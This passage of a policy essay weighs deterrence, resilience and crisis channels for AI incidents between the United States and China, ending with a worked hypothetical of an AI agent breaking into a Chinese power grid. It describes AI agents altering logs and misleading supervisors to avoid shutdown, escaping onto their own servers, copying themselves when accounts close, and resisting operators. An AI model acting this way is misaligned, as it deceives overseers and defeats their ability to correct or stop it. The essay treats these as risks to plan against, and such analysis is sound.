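Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. A government might misread its rival and attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so it is better to discuss red lines and inspections in advance. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives this some support, since in its simplest model of the race both countries end up sabotaging each other even though they would grow faster by cooperating. However, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*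 distinguishes MAIM as a prediction from MAIM as a recommendation. Governments may well be tempted to sabotage each other, but it does not follow that they should plan to.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can be somewhat vague. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would lead it to use nuclear weapons, and nobody has brought down its power grid. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. And they think MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing a project is itself a deterrent.

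That last reply does not solve the problem of false alarms. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to signal to the rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that mistakes the sabotage for a bug will miss the signal, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against an innocent government.

Governments might not go as far as physical attacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that the United States or China would go to war with another nuclear power over something that looked harmless. They might risk war if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, but the rival would have strong reason to hide this.

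Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own infrastructure harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. Wohlstetter and Schelling wanted something similar for nuclear forces. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would give one country control over the other. If he is wrong, resilience might not be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a rival could see heavy protection of data centres as a serious escalation.

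Resilience still has a clear advantage over sabotage when the alarm is false. A government that strengthens its own power grid has spent some money, but one that resorts to sabotage has attacked a country that was doing nothing wrong.

### Where the comparison breaks down

American planners knew roughly what a missile launch would look like in infrared, and their government owned the sensors. Even secret nuclear tests left physical traces that air filters could collect, but no such filter would detect the first superintelligence. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, British and American aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive material from the first Soviet test, and some senior American officials still would not believe the evidence.

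NORAD's officers could look at satellite data without a company's permission, but private companies hold most of the evidence that an AI intrusion usually leaves. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which players advised an American president during a huge cyberattack. The players realised that the government could see little of the AI's behaviour for itself and would depend on the owners of the affected networks. Many also thought the government might need help from AI companies.

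The timing of an AI crisis is also less predictable. Nuclear planners could draw up a timetable for a missile attack. AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people could intervene, or people might slowly become so dependent on AI that they could no longer switch it off. Requiring governments to report an incident within an hour makes sense only if somebody can tell when it began.

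The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI system may act against the wishes of the people running it. Nuclear missiles had no aims of their own, and codes and paired officers protected them against disobedient people. An AI agent, however, could plan and carry out an intrusion that nobody had ordered. The victim would see a purposeful attack, even though the operators could honestly call it an accident.

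*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) therefore separates three questions about an AI cyber operation: which state's system carried it out, who deployed the system, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not settle the others. In the espionage case that *Designing escalation criteria* would have passed on, a group linked to China used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic, against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. A victim who had identified only the model might have suspected the United States.

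Delay can make it harder to find out who is responsible for an escaped AI agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that investigators can at first trace the agent to the company that built it, but that this becomes harder as the agent acquires its own servers. A cautious government that waits a week before asking questions may lose the best evidence.

### When the AI or the government lies

American nuclear planners prepared more thoroughly for a surprise attack than for false information. An AI crisis channel designed only for genuine accidents would have the opposite weakness, because some AI incidents will be attacks and some reports of accidents will be false.

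An AI agent might alter its logs or mislead its supervisors to avoid being shut down. An American official could then assure China in good faith that the company had stopped the agent, when the agent had only hidden. Companies therefore need records that their agents can't change, and senders should state in each message how they know what they report.

A government could also order an attack and blame an AI. This excuse would be more believable than a few years ago because agents have broken into other organisations on their own. Even if a channel carried only technical facts, as Elmgren and Koh want, the receiving government would still have to decide whether they were true. It could check some of them, such as when a company closed an account, against its own logs.

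AI advisers may not make governments less suspicious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and the model responsible had to decide whether to admit it. The opposing models treated these accidents as evidence of intent. Twenty-one simulated games are weak evidence about a real crisis, but the KGB's instructions for RYAN encouraged the same mistake.

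### A hypothetical break-in at a power company

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company and reaches computers that control part of a regional grid, but has not cut off any power. Engineers trace the connection to a data centre in the United States and find signs that the agent runs on an American model. This case shows why the first response should not depend on a guess about who is responsible.

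| Reading | What has happened | Natural response | Danger if the reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attack | The American government ordered the intrusion | Retaliate, or put forces on alert | China attacks a country that has had an accident or is itself a victim |
| Crime | A gang has rented the servers and the model to extort money | Ask the American police for help | A hostile state gains time |
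| Malfunction | A company's agent has strayed from its task, but its operators can stop it | Wait for the company to switch it off | An agent that nobody can stop gains time to spread |
| Loss of control | The agent is resisting its operators, who cannot stop it | Help American engineers find every copy | China shows its defences to an attacker |

The players in the RAND exercises had a similar problem. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

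The trace to an American data centre would not help Chinese officials much, because it fits all four explanations. Suppose they put the chances at 40 per cent for a state attack, 30 for crime, 20 for malfunction and 10 for loss of control. An American company then provides records showing that the agent came from one of its own tests. If such records would turn up in 80 per cent of malfunctions and losses of control, but only 5 per cent of attackers or criminals could fake them, the chance of a state attack falls to about 7 per cent. The chance of loss of control rises to 29 per cent, which gives China more reason to worry about the agent.

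Some first steps make sense whichever explanation is right. The power company should disconnect its control computers from outside networks and run that part of the grid by hand. It should also copy its logs to a place the agent can't reach, because police, engineers and military planners would all need them.

The Chinese government should meanwhile use the crisis channel to send the United States the time of the intrusion and the addresses of the servers, without accusing anyone. It should ask American officials to have the agent stopped and its records kept. If the American government ordered the attack, China has told it little it did not already know. If the intrusion was a crime, police can start looking for the customer who rented the servers. If a company's agent malfunctioned, the company can switch it off. If the agent is out of control, engineers can start searching for it while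 the evidence is recent. They should try to close all its known accounts at the same time, because an agent that noticed the first closure might copy itself elsewhere.

China should also delay retaliation and public accusations while it compares its own logs with the American records, though it can keep defending its network. The response to its request would provide some evidence about the cause. If the intrusion stopped as soon as the company closed one account, loss of control would be less likely, but a government that had ordered the attack could have stopped it just as quickly. If the agent reappeared on new servers after the company tried to shut it down, a simple malfunction would be much less plausible.

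These steps need preparation. Disconnecting the control computers could itself cause a blackout if the staff had never practised running the grid by hand. The RAND players wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, no matter who was to blame, and thought the United States did not have one.
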